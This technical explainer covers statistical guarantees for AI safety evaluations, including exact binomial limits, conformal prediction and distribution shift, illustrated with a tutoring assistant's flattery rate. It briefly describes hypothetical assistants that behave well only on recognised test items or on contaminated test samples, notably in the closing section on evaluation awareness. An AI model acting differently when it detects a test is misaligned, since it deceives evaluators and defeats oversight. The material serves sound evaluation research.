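*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version, which allows 2.5 percent of error for the upper limit and 2.5 percent for the lower. For 1,000 clean draws, its upper limit is 0.37 percent, slightly higher than the one-sided limit from the same data. Either version is fine if the tester chooses it before seeing the results.

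Nazeri and colleagues also sample from a different distribution. They have the model answer one prompt repeatedly, so all the randomness comes from how the model picks each word. In their example, they saw no harmful responses at one randomness setting and four at a higher one. A thousand clean replies to one prompt give the same upper limit of 0.30 percent as one clean reply to each of a thousand prompts, but the first limit applies only to that one prompt.

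A sample with no failures gives a lower limit of zero on the failure rate, which doesn't help someone who suspects that a failure is possible but rare. Nazeri and colleagues get a better lower limit by searching for harmful responses to a prompt and adding up the probabilities that the model assigns to them. The total can't exceed the true probability of harm on that prompt, so this limit has no sampling error. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, and it works only for failures that later words can't undo. Flattery in place of a correct answer doesn't qualify, because the assistant may open with praise and correct the student in the next sentence.

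### What the 95 percent describes

The 95 percent is a property of the method. If many reviewers test the same assistant, each with a new sample of 1,000, and each computes a limit in this way, at most 5 percent of them will report a limit below the true rate. If the true rate were 0.4 percent, a reviewer's limit would be too low only if the sample contained no failures, which happens 1.8 percent of the time, since a single failure raises the limit to 0.47 percent. If the true rate were 0.2 percent, no reviewer's limit would be too low, because the lowest limit the method can give with this sample size is 0.30 percent.

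Chaudhary and colleagues write that such an interval contains the true probability with probability 1 − *δ*, where *δ* is the allowed error. That is correct before the tester draws the sample, while the interval is still random. Afterwards, whether there is a 95 percent chance that this assistant's rate is below 0.30 percent also depends on how common different rates are among assistants.

For example, suppose that 99 percent of the assistants on the market flatter at a rate of 0.4 percent and the other 1 percent never flatter. The first kind produces a clean sample in 1.8 percent of tests and the second kind always does. About 64 percent of the assistants with clean samples are then of the first kind, and the reported limit is wrong for them. The method still errs in fewer than 5 percent of all tests. If suppliers publish only the clean reports, most of the limits a buyer sees could easily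 be wrong.

### Hoeffding's inequality

The exact method requires a yes-or-no verdict on each reply. If the grader instead rates the severity of flattery from 0 to 1, the tester needs a bound on an average. Hoeffding's inequality supplies one for independent draws of any quantity between 0 and 1. In its simple form, the upper limit is

observed average + √( ln(1/*δ*) / (2*n*) ).

For *n* = 1,000 and *δ* = 0.05, the added term is 3.9 percentage points whatever the tester observed. The reviewer would need about 166,000 clean replies to get down to 0.30 percent with this formula. A tighter form of the inequality accounts for the lower variance of an average near zero. The table compares the three on yes-or-no verdicts.

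| Failures in 1,000 draws | Exact limit | Tighter Hoeffding | Simple Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 3.9% |
| 1 | 0.47% | 0.57% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 0.77% | 0.94% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 1.69% | 1.98% | 4.9% |

When a sample has no failures, the tighter form agrees with the exact method because its formula reduces to (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers have no reason to use either inequality for simple counts of failures, and *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) recommends always using the exact binomial limit for them.

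### One fixed model and a class of models

These limits don't depend on the model's size, because the reviewer chose the model before drawing the messages and so had only one rate to bound. Learning theorists usually study a harder case, in which a training algorithm picks a model after seeing the data. They prove PAC ("probably approximately correct") bounds, which hold for every model in a class at once. With probability at least 1 − *δ* over the draw of the sample, every model in the class has a true error rate within *ε* of its error rate on the sample. The reviewer's limit is a PAC bound for a class that contains only one model.

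Larger classes of models need larger samples. For an infinite class, the relevant measure of size is the VC dimension *d*, the largest number of inputs to which models in the class can assign yes-or-no labels in every possible combination. A sample of order (*d* ln(1/*ε*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *ε*² is enough. This bound is rarely useful for neural networks. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) observes that numerous attempts to prove such bounds for even fairly small networks have failed to preserve reasonable accuracy. The tutoring company doesn't need such a bound if it draws its messages after the supplier has finished the model.

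The company does need one, for a small class, if it uses the same test to choose a model. Suppose it runs 20 assistants on the same 1,000 messages, picks one with no failures and reports an upper limit of 0.30 percent on its failure rate. If every assistant had a true failure rate just above 0.30 percent, each would have about a 5 percent chance of showing no failures. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one showed no failures would be 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. The company would then publish a false limit, even though it had computed all 20 limits correctly.

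The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error among the candidates. Each assistant gets 0.05/20 = 0.0025, and the limit after a sample with no failures becomes 1 − 0.0025^(1/1000), or 0.60 percent. This holds even if the assistants tend to fail on the same messages. To get back to 0.30 percent, the company would have to run all 20 on 2,000 messages, or 40,000 replies in all. Choosing a winner on the first 1,000 messages and then testing only the winner on 1,000 new ones would take 21,000 replies. The uncorrected limit applies to the second test because the company chose the winner before drawing the new messages.

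A company that tries 20 versions of its instructions on one assistant needs the same correction. If it writes each new version in response to the failures of the last, a correction for 20 versions is too small, because different failures would have led it to write different versions. A fresh sample solves this problem too.

### Conformal prediction

Papers on the reliability of machine learning often include a guarantee of "90 percent coverage", which is easy to mistake for a limit on failures. The guarantee usually comes from *conformal prediction*, which puts an interval or set around a prediction. Its proof differs from the one above.

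Suppose the tutoring company wants to know how a teacher would rate the flattery in each reply, using a slider from 0 to 100. Teachers have time to rate 999 replies. An automated grader rates every reply on the same scale, and nobody used the teachers' 999 ratings to build it. *Split* conformal prediction keeps the data for building a predictor separate from the data for calibrating it in this way. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a procedure that works as follows for the company:

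1. For each of the *n* = 999 replies, compute a score: the distance between the teacher's rating and the grader's.
2. Choose an error level, here *α* = 0.1, and sort the scores from smallest to largest. Take the score at rank ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is the 900th. Call it *q*.
3. For a new reply, report the interval from the grader's rating minus *q* to the grader's rating plus *q*. If *q* is 12 and the grader gives 30, the interval runs from 18 to 42.

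The interval will contain the teacher's rating of the new reply with probability at least 90 percent. The only assumption is that the 999 rated replies and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). If the teacher also rated the new reply, there would be 1,000 scores. If no two are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The interval contains the teacher's rating exactly when the new score is no larger than *q*, which happens when its rank is 900 or lower. The probability is therefore 900/1,000. In general it is ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉/(*n* + 1), which is never below 1 − *α*.

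The rank uses *n* + 1 because the new reply also takes a place in the ordering. This matters most in small samples. With nine rated replies, *q* is the largest of the nine scores. With eight, the formula gives rank nine, but there are only eight scores, so the only interval with guaranteed coverage is the whole slider.

Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Messages drawn from a file without replacement are exchangeable but not independent, because each draw changes what remains. The difference can matter for language models. Suppose a supplier tosses a coin each morning and serves one of two versions all day, one that never flatters and one that flatters on 2 percent of the pool. The replies within a day are exchangeable, and the rate over many days is 1 percent. A reviewer who tests on a single day will find no flattery at least half the time and report a limit of 0.30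 percent, which is correct for that day's version but too low for the service as a whole. The conformal guarantee still holds for the next reply on the same day, on average over days.

The averaging also covers the calibration sample. Once the teachers have rated their 999 replies, *q* is fixed, and so is the share of future replies that the interval covers. Some sets of 999 give a *q* that is too small. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that, if no two scores can be equal, this share follows a Beta distribution exactly, which here is Beta(900, 100). This is because replacing each score with the fraction of the population that scores lower gives 999 random numbers uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the 900th smallest of them has that distribution. Its mean is 0.9 and its standard deviation is about 0.0095, so coverage usually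 falls between 88 and 92 percent. About one calibration set in twenty gives less than 88.4 percent.

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the distribution's lower tail determines how often a tester gets an unlucky calibration set. A company can guard against an unlucky set by controlling the tail directly, as *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) does for predictions about where a moving system could end up. With 999 rated replies, the company would use roughly the 915th score instead of the 900th. Its intervals would be slightly wider, but it could be 95 percent confident that they cover at least 90 percent of future replies.

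None of this limits how often the assistant flatters. The 90 percent refers to how often an interval contains a teacher's rating, so an assistant that flattered every student could still have intervals with perfect coverage. A useless grader could too. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that a predictor can reach any level of coverage by returning every possible label, which for the company would mean reporting "0 to 100" each time. The proof also requires new replies to come from the same distribution as the rated ones, though later methods relax this for some kinds of shift. It does not guarantee anything about a particular input.

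### From prediction sets to a bound on failures

Bates and colleagues also calibrate a threshold, but they let the user choose which loss the guarantee limits. The user sets a tolerable average loss *α* and an allowed error probability *δ*. The procedure returns a prediction set whose true average loss is at most *α*, with probability at least 1 − *δ* over the calibration sample. The loss must never grow as the set gets larger. In their opening example, a brain scan, the loss is 100 for failing to list a stroke among the possible diagnoses and 0.1 for failing to list "normal".

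They prove the result for any risk that never rises as a setting is increased, so it also applies to a filter. Suppose the tutoring company withholds each reply that the automated grader finds too flattering and sends it to a teacher. The loss is 1 if a flattering reply reaches the student and 0 otherwise, so a stricter filter can't raise the average loss. The company runs 1,000 messages, computes the exact upper limit at each filter setting, and picks the least strict setting where the limit is below its target both there and at every stricter setting. If the target is 0.5 percent, the chosen setting can let through at most one flattering reply in the 1,000, since two would raise the limit to 0.63 percent.

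The company has examined many settings on the same messages, but it doesn't have to correct for choosing among them as it did with the 20 assistants. Suppose the true rate at one setting is exactly 0.5 percent. The rule lets the company choose a less strict setting, with a higher true rate, only if the computed limit at this setting is also below 0.5 percent. The limit would then be below the true rate, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. Choosing any setting with a true rate above 0.5 percent requires this same error, so the chance of doing so is also at most 5 percent.

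The argument fails when the risk can go up as well as down, or when the options have no natural order, as with ten versions of the company's instructions. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) instead tests, for each version, the hypothesis that its true rate is above the target. The company computes a *p*-value for each hypothesis, a number that would fall below any given level *u* with probability at most *u* if the hypothesis were true. It then rejects hypotheses in a way that keeps the chance of even one false rejection at most *δ*. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, every version whose hypothesis is rejected meets the target. The company may choose among those versions by any other criterion, such as how clearly the assistant explains things, and may use the same data to do so.

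For a target of 0.5 percent, a version with no failures in 1,000 messages has a *p*-value of 0.995^1000, or about 0.0067. If the company splits an error of 0.05 evenly over ten versions, each needs a *p*-value of 0.005 or less, so even this version would not pass. It would pass with no failures in about 1,060 messages. The company can instead rank the versions from most to least promising before the test, then test them in that order at the full 0.05 until one does not pass. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this also controls the error. A version with one failure in 1,000 messages would then pass, with a *p*-value of 0.040. But if the version ranked first does not pass, the procedure ends and the company approves none of them.

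With a single option, *Learn then Test* amounts to the reviewer's original calculation, because rejecting the hypothesis that the rate is above 0.5 percent is the same as finding an upper limit below 0.5 percent. The methods therefore turn the conformal idea back into a rate claim, and they require independent draws, as the original calculation does.

### Related prompts

Testers often write prompts from templates. Suppose that instead of drawing from the pool, the reviewer writes 100 templates, such as "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney, am I right?", and makes ten variants of each by changing the wording. The assistant flatters on none of the 1,000. If it tends to treat variants of a template alike, these are worth fewer than 1,000 independent prompts. Survey statisticians use a standard approximation for this. With *m* variants per template and a correlation *ρ* between the verdicts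 on two variants of the same template, the effective sample size is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

For *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.5, the effective sample size is 1,000/5.5, or about 182, which raises the upper limit from 0.30 percent to about 1.6 percent.

The reviewer can't estimate *ρ* from these results, because 1,000 identical verdicts don't show which ones vary together. The 0.5 has to come from earlier tests that found failures. A reviewer without such tests can assume the worst case, in which all ten variants of a template always get the same verdict. There are then effectively 100 independent prompts, and the limit is 3.0 percent. This limit holds for any amount of similarity within templates, provided that the reviewer drew the templates independently from some larger collection. If the reviewer made them up, there is no distribution of templates for the limit to apply to.

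Similar messages in the pool are not a problem by themselves, because independence depends on how the messages are drawn. The file may contain 500 versions of the question about Australia, but as long as each draw gives every message the same chance, the draws are independent and the limit for the pool is correct. Chaudhary and colleagues designed their language Lumos to guarantee this independence. A Lumos test draws each prompt separately at random from a graph of related scenarios, so even prompts that share a template are independent samples from the stated distribution.

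### A grader that misses failures

The calculations so far assume that the grader is always right. Suppose instead that it catches only 80 percent of the flattery and never flags a reply wrongly. It then flags replies at a rate of 0.8*p*. A clean sample shows that this rate is at most 0.30 percent, so *p* is at most 0.30/0.8, or about 0.37 percent. This correction is small, but it assumes that the reviewer knows the 80 percent figure exactly.

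The reviewer would have to estimate the grader's catch rate. Suppose teachers collect 50 flattering replies and the grader catches 40. The reviewer can split the allowed error, using 2.5 percent for the assistant's flagged rate and 2.5 percent for the grader's catch rate. The flagged rate is then at most 0.37 percent, and the true catch rate could be as low as 66 percent. Dividing the first by the second gives a limit of 0.56 percent, almost twice the original. More test messages would lower only the limit on the flagged rate. To estimate the catch rate more precisely, teachers would have to find more flattering replies, which is slow if the assistant rarely flatters.

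The 50 replies also need to resemble the flattery the assistant would produce on the pool. If the teachers wrote them by hand, their flattery may be more obvious than the assistant's, and the grader's 80 percent would be too high. A grader that is itself a language model may also make the same factual errors as the assistant. If both treat Sydney as the capital of Australia, the assistant will praise the student who gives that answer and the grader won't flag the praise. Such a grader could catch 95 percent of flattery overall but none on the questions where the assistant is most likely to fail.

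False alarms have the opposite effect. If the true rate is 0.1 percent and the grader wrongly flags 1 percent of good replies, it will flag about 11 replies in 1,000, of which perhaps one is flattery. The exact limit for 11 failures is 1.8 percent, eighteen times the true rate. The limit is still valid because it errs on the cautious side, but it is close to useless. Having teachers check the 11 flagged replies would fix most of the problem with little work. Missed failures have no such simple fix, because they are among the 989 replies the grader did not flag.

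### Test items the model has already seen

The exact limit also assumes that nobody used the 1,000 messages to build the assistant. Developers train language models on much of the public internet, so a tester often can't rule this out. Talwar asks whether an evaluator can avoid this assumption. In this setting, a learner and an evaluator receive the same random sample of inputs with correct answers. The learner may use the sample in any way to build a model. The evaluator sees only the model's outputs on that sample and must estimate how the model performs on the whole distribution.

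For most distributions, this is impossible. Suppose the tutoring pool holds 100,000 equally likely messages, and a supplier has obtained the 1,000 that the reviewer will use. Consider an assistant that never flatters, and a second that gives the same replies as the first on those 1,000 messages but flatters on all the others. The reviewer sees no difference between them and has to give both the same estimate, but their true rates are 0 and 99 percent, so any estimate is off by at least 49.5 percentage points for one of them.

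Talwar's general proof builds the same pair of models for any distribution. Let *τ* be the difference in score between a good and a bad response to an input, which is 1 for a yes-or-no verdict. If an evaluator with *k* samples can keep its average error below *e*, then some set of at most *k* inputs must carry all but 2*e*/*τ* of the probability. For yes-or-no verdicts, an evaluator who wants an error of 5 points from 1,000 messages needs a distribution in which at most 1,000 distinct messages make up at least 90 percent of what users send. Talwar calls a distribution "amenable" if a small number of inputs carries nearly all of its probability. A better statistic can't remove this requirement, because the two models give the evaluator identical data.

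Talwar also proves the converse. If a distribution is amenable, the evaluator can check the common inputs and count everything else as a failure, and the estimate won't be far off. Talwar's example is a chatbot in a transit agency's app. Many users will ask it how much a monthly pass costs, and a correct answer counts even if the chatbot memorized it. Removing that question from the test because it appeared in the training data would make the estimate worse.

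The converse, however, requires many examples. Suppose 100 questions account for 95 percent of the app's traffic. To guarantee an estimate within 20 percentage points with 90 percent confidence, Talwar's formula for questions with a single correct answer requires about 262,000 examples. Hoeffding's inequality requires 38 if the examples are fresh. Talwar's number is so much larger because it allows for a learner that has seen the sample and arranged the model's errors to fall on questions that look equally common in the sample but are not. A supplier who merely trained on the internet is unlikely to have done that, so the formula overstates the number of examples needed for ordinary contamination.

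Conversations with an assistant are probably not amenable. Talwar cites a finding that more than 30 percent of real ChatGPT prompts fall into one of 66 tasks, and a count of Reddit comments in which 10,000 words account for nearly 93 percent of all word occurrences. The word count is good evidence that someone could use a moderate list of words to test a program that reads English aloud. The finding about tasks is weaker evidence for amenability, since two prompts for the same task are still different inputs. An assistant may correct one student's mistake about Australia and praise another's, even though both asked it to check a fact.

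The evaluator may be able to send the model new inputs without knowing the correct answers. Talwar shows that this helps in some mathematical settings, where the correct answers follow a rule simple enough for the evaluator to detect and repair deviations from it. Nobody has such a rule for students' questions. But the evaluator can detect some failures without a stored answer, for instance by looking up whether a web address in a reply exists. For behavior of this kind, the evaluator needs only new inputs, and the exact limit applies to them. The tutoring company is in nearly as good a position, because its teachers can look up the answers to 1,000 new factual questions.

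Contaminated tests may still be good enough for comparing models. Talwar cites work in which image classifiers did noticeably worse on new pictures than on the old benchmark, but their ranking stayed largely the same. A company that only wants to choose the less sycophantic of two assistants might therefore accept an old test, but it couldn't quote the sycophancy rate it measured.

The exact limit requires the reviewer to draw the sample independently of how the supplier built the model. If the supplier had trained the model on the entire pool and the reviewer then drew 1,000 messages at random from that pool, the limit of 0.30 percent would still be correct, because it describes the assistant's behavior across the pool. The assistant might behave worse on the students' own messages.

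## Proofs about a changed distribution

The limit of 0.30 percent holds for messages from the tutoring pool, but the company wants to know about next term's students. Let *P* be the evaluation distribution, *Q* the deployment distribution, and *h*(*x*) the probability that the assistant flatters when it receives message *x*. The flattery rates in the pool and next term are

*r*(*P*) = Σ *P*(*x*) *h*(*x*) and *r*(*Q*) = Σ *Q*(*x*) *h*(*x*),

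where both sums run over all possible messages. Using the same *h* in both sums assumes that the assistant will respond to any given message next term just as it did in the test. That premise alone gives no limit, since next term's messages could all be ones that lead the assistant to flatter. The company also needs a premise about how far *Q* can be from *P*.

### Two limits on the deployed rate

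The *total variation distance* between *P* and *Q*, or TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of messages. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no messages in common. Subtracting one rate from the other gives

*r*(*Q*) − *r*(*P*) = Σ (*Q*(*x*) − *P*(*x*)) *h*(*x*).

Only messages that are more common in deployment than in the pool can make this sum larger. Call the set of those messages *A*. Since *h* is never above 1, the sum is at most *Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*), which is at most the total variation distance. Therefore

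*r*(*Q*) ≤ *r*(*P*) + TV(*P*, *Q*).

If the distance is 0.05, the company's limit rises from 0.30 percent to 5.3 percent, still with 95 percent confidence. The deployed rate would reach 5.3 percent if 5 percent of the messages changed from ones that never lead to flattery to ones that always do. A larger test would hardly lower the limit, because the distance adds 5 percentage points however rare flattery is in the pool.

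A premise about the *density ratio*, *w*(*x*) = *Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*), gives a limit that stays low when the behavior is rare. Suppose that no message is more than *B* times as likely in deployment as in the pool. Then

*r*(*Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) *w*(*x*) *h*(*x*) ≤ *B* × *r*(*P*).

With *B* = 10, the limit is 3 percent. The rate would reach it if every message that leads to flattery became ten times as common.

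The earlier example with two languages shows how different the limits can be. Portuguese messages make up 10 percent of the pool. The assistant flatters on 5 percent of them and on 0.1 percent of the English ones, or 0.59 percent overall. If 40 percent of next term's messages are in Portuguese and nothing changes within either language, the flattery rate rises to 2.06 percent. The density ratio is 4 for Portuguese messages and two-thirds for English ones, so the ratio limit is 2.36 percent. The total variation distance is 0.3, which gives a limit of 30.6 percent.

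The ratio limit cannot be used when deployment includes something absent from the pool. If one student in a thousand sends a photograph and the pool contains no photographs, no finite *B* exists. The total variation distance is still only 0.001 if the other messages keep their proportions, so it adds a tenth of a percentage point to the bound.

### Estimating the shift

The company can't calculate either quantity from its 1,000 test messages, because they all came from *P*. The same sample would be equally likely whether next term's students resembled the pool closely or not at all. Information about *Q* has to come from elsewhere, such as last year's enrollment figures or a trial with real students.

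We can't measure the distance directly, even from a large file of real messages. Almost every message longer than a few words is unique, so two samples may share no messages even if they come from the same distribution. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) says that estimating the total variation distance is impractical without knowing the probability densities.

The company could train a classifier to tell pool messages from students' messages. If half the messages come from each source, the best possible classifier is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two sources. A classifier that is right 60 percent of the time shows that the distance is at least 0.2. But a classifier that does no better than chance doesn't show that the distance is small, since a better one might exist. The company needs an upper bound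 on the distance, and this method gives only lower bounds.

Comparing summaries has the same weakness. The pool and the students' messages could match in language, length and subject and still differ in how often the writer argues. The distance between summaries can't be larger than the distance between full messages, but it can be much smaller.

If the company has a random sample of real messages and can grade the replies, it should skip these calculations and compute the exact limit for that sample. The methods below are useful when it knows only a few facts about next term, or has real messages but too few teachers to judge the replies.

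### Reweighting the test

*Covariate shift* occurs when the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of outcomes for a given input doesn't. If the company knows the density ratio, it can correct for this shift by multiplying each verdict by the message's *importance weight*, *w*(*x*). The average of these products is an unbiased estimate of the deployed rate.

Suppose that the sample contains 900 English messages, one of which leads to flattery, and 100 Portuguese messages, five of which do. The unweighted rate is 0.6 percent. If 40 percent of next term's messages will be in Portuguese, the weighted rate is

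(1 × 2/3 + 5 × 4)/1,000 ≈ 2.07 percent.

The five Portuguese cases now account for nearly the whole estimate, so chance has more influence on it. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

(Σ *w*ᵢ)² / Σ *w*ᵢ²,

which is 500 here. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, call the formula a popular heuristic, and it can mislead a tester who finds no failures. Putting 500 clean draws into the exact formula gives a limit of 0.60 percent. But all the flattery might occur in Portuguese, and then 1,000 clean draws from the pool rule out only deployed rates above 1.2 percent, which is also the density ratio limit.

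The company can get a valid limit from a smaller sample by discarding English messages at random. It keeps all 100 Portuguese messages and each English one with probability one-sixth, which leaves about 250 messages that follow next term's distribution. If none of the 250 leads to flattery, the exact limit is again 1.2 percent.

Some methods cap the largest weights to make estimates more stable. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, where they used results on existing programming benchmarks to predict the scores of four CodeLlama models on other benchmarks. Their average error of 1.1 percent is encouraging, but they did not test predictions about users' requests. Capping also has a drawback for safety tests, because it reduces the influence of the inputs that the test underrepresents most.

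### Weighted conformal prediction

Reweighting can also correct the intervals around teachers' ratings. Suppose the intervals have 90 percent coverage in the pool. They contain the teacher's rating for 92 percent of English replies but only 72 percent of Portuguese ones. If the share of Portuguese replies rises from 10 to 40 percent, coverage falls to 84 percent without reweighting.

Tibshirani and colleagues restore the coverage by giving each calibration case a weight proportional to its density ratio. For a new message *x*, case *i* receives the weight

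*w*(*x*ᵢ) / (Σ *w*(*x*ⱼ) + *w*(*x*)),

where the sum runs over the calibration cases. The new message's own share of the weight, *w*(*x*) over the same total, goes to a score of infinity. The company then sorts the scores and moves up the list until it has accumulated 90 percent of the weight, instead of counting 90 percent of the cases. The score at that point sets the width of the interval.

The proof requires covariate shift, a known density ratio and calibration data in which every kind of deployed input can occur. The ratio only needs to be known up to a constant factor, because the constant cancels. If the new message is of a kind that is very rare in the calibration data, its weight may exceed 10 percent of the total. The threshold is then infinite and the interval covers the whole slider, so the company can at least see that it has too little evidence.

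Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They split the data at random 5,000 times and created a shift. Ordinary intervals with a 90 percent target averaged 90.2 percent coverage without the shift and 82.2 percent with it. Weighted intervals that used the true density ratio averaged 90.8 percent coverage under the shift, though coverage varied more from one split to the next. The experiment confirms the theorem in a case where the researchers knew the ratio because they had created the shift.

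*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* applies similar weights to *label shift*, in which the mix of outcomes changes but the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same. This is of little use for estimating a flattery rate, because the company would have to know how much more common flattery will be next term to calculate the weights.

### Guarantees for a set of nearby distributions

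A company that can't determine next term's distribution might still assume that it lies within some distance of the pool. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) construct prediction sets that keep their coverage for every distribution within that distance. They measure distance with a family of formulas called *f*-divergences, one of which is half the average of (*w* − 1)² over the pool. The full average, *V*, is the variance of the density ratio.

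If an interval has coverage *β* in the pool, its coverage in deployment is at least

*β* − √( *V β* (1 − *β*) ).

The same reasoning gives a limit on flattery. With *r* for the rate in the pool, the deployed rate is at most

*r* + √( *V r* (1 − *r*) ).

This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because the difference between the two rates is the covariance of *w* and *h* over the pool. A covariance can't exceed the product of the standard deviations, and the variance of *h* is at most *r*(1 − *r*).

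The table applies the three limits to the pool with two languages, where the true rate is 0.59 percent. The last column gives the size of the unweighted sample that would be about as informative as 1,000 weighted messages.

| Portuguese messages next term | True deployed rate | Density ratio limit | Variance limit | Total variation limit | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.08% | 1.18% | 3.1% | 10.6% | 900 |
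| 40% | 2.06% | 2.36% | 8.2% | 30.6% | 500 |
| 90% | 4.51% | 5.31% | 21.0% | 80.6% | 123 |

For prediction intervals, the company would use a stricter threshold, roughly the 963rd of its 999 scores instead of the 900th. This would keep 90 percent coverage under every shift with the same *V* as the table's first row, so the company would not need to know that the shift was about language.

The company still has to choose the size of the range. Cauchois and colleagues give a procedure for estimating plausible shifts from variation within the data, which they describe as well motivated but heuristic. They also question assuming covariate shift, which they consider no more plausible in practice than other kinds of change, especially when an unobserved factor affects the outcome. Their own guarantee only requires the distribution of scores to stay within range, so it allows the response to a given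 input to change. This doesn't help when the score is a yes-or-no verdict, because the distribution of scores is then just the flattery rate, and assuming that it stays within range assumes the limit the company is trying to prove.

### Coverage without exchangeability

Calibration data often come from different times, so there may be no single *P*. Suppose that teachers rated ten replies a day for 100 days while students' habits slowly changed. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bound the resulting loss of coverage without assuming any particular form of change. They give each calibration case a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance. Let *Z* be the full sequence of cases, including the new one, and let *Z*ⁱ be the same sequence with case *i* and the new case swapped. Coverage falls below its target by at most

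Σ *w*ᵢ TV(*Z*, *Z*ⁱ) / (1 + Σ *w*ᵢ).

If the cases are exchangeable, swapping two of them leaves the distribution unchanged, so the loss is zero. If the cases are independent, each TV(*Z*, *Z*ⁱ) is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case *i* and the new case.

Suppose this distance grows by 0.001 for each day of a rating's age. With equal weights, the company could lose about 10 percentage points of coverage. If the company halves the weight for every ten days of age, the possible loss is about 3 points, but its 1,000 ratings then carry only as much information as about 290 equally weighted ones. Barber and colleagues applied similar weights to data on electricity use in Australia. Over a long stretch of the data, the coverage of ordinary intervals fell far below 90 percent, while the coverage of weighted intervals stayed close to 90 percent.

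These weights limit the damage from a small, unknown change, whereas density ratios can correct even a large change that the tester knows exactly.

The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Barber and colleagues show that the distance between prediction errors can replace the distance between full cases. This often helps with text, because messages may change in many ways without changing how far the grader is from the teacher. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) uses a smaller distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions, and gives an example where 90 percent coverage is provable with it but not with total variation. All of these distances require information about the deployed cases.

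### Reweighting ratings of language models

In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) adapt reweighting to evaluations in which people rate a language model's output. They want to estimate the average rating in a target population when the only human ratings come from different people rating different conversations. They also allow for raters who decline to judge some of the material.

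The tutoring company could use their method if teachers had rated replies to the pool and it also had unrated replies from a trial with students. It would first train a program to predict teachers' ratings, using an automated grader's score as one of the inputs. The estimate for the students is then

average prediction for the students' replies + weighted average of (teacher's rating − prediction) in the pool.

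Each weight is the density ratio divided by the probability that a teacher completes the rating. If the predictions average 6 on the students' replies and the weighted error in the pool is 1.5, the estimate is 7.5.

The method is *doubly robust*, meaning it gives a valid estimate if either its predictions or its weights are accurate enough. If the predictions are accurate, their errors average zero whatever the weights are, and if the weights are accurate, the second term corrects the average error in the predictions. This matters for text, where density ratios are hard to estimate and a few large weights can dominate the result. Guerdan and colleagues reduce the problem by converting the text into a short list of numbers before estimating the weights.

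They tested the method on one synthetic dataset and two partly synthetic ones, adding the sampling bias themselves. Its confidence intervals remained valid under more bias than those of competing methods. They didn't test the assumption that people with the same recorded characteristics would, on average, give the same content the same rating in both populations. The intervals are also proven valid only for large samples, unlike the exact limit for 1,000 draws.

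Other recent methods make similar assumptions. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, derive a score weighted toward deployment, but their experiments test only a different estimator from the same paper. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for AI agents that operate phone apps, weights its calibration cases by how often each app appears in deployment. It also caps the weights, and the paper does not claim the exact guarantee for the result.

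### Changed responses and missing inputs

Reweighting fails if the assistant's response to a given message changes. Suppose next term's students send the same mix of messages as the pool, so the total variation distance is zero and every density ratio is 1. *h* is still a different function if the supplier has released a new version, or if the company has added web search or told the assistant to "always be encouraging". The old test then sets no limit on the new rate, however large the sample was. The company has to repeat the test or find an independent reason to think the change has little effect.

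The same problem can occur with an unchanged assistant if the company describes the messages too coarsely. Suppose the assistant flatters in reply to 2 percent of Portuguese messages from students who haven't argued and 20 percent of those from students who have. If one in six Portuguese messages in the pool comes from a student who has argued, the rate for Portuguese is 5 percent. If half come from such students next term, the rate is 11 percent. With 40 percent of messages in Portuguese, the deployed rate would be 4.46 percent, but weights based only on language would predict 2.06 percent. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a missing variable can bias both the density ratio and a model that predicts outcomes. A doubly robust method may therefore lose both of its protections.

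The other failure occurs when deployment contains inputs that the test can't draw, such as photographs. No weighting of the pool's messages can show how the assistant responds to such inputs, but the company can still get a limit if it knows how common they are. Suppose that 2 percent of next term's messages include photographs and the rest follow the pool's distribution. Counting every message with a photograph as a failure gives a limit of 0.98 × 0.30 + 2, or about 2.3 percent. The company could also send these messages to a teacher, so that the assistant answers only the kinds of messages it was tested on, but this only works for differences that the company can detect.

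### Tests that a model can recognize

Evaluation awareness is a case of missing inputs when the model can see the clue that reveals the test. Suppose that every message in the pool begins with an item number, such as "Item 417", and no student ever writes one. The pool and next term's messages then have no message in common, so the total variation distance between them is 1 and no finite density ratio exists. An assistant could give corrections when a message has an item number and flattery when it doesn't, and a tester who drew only from the pool would never see the flattery.

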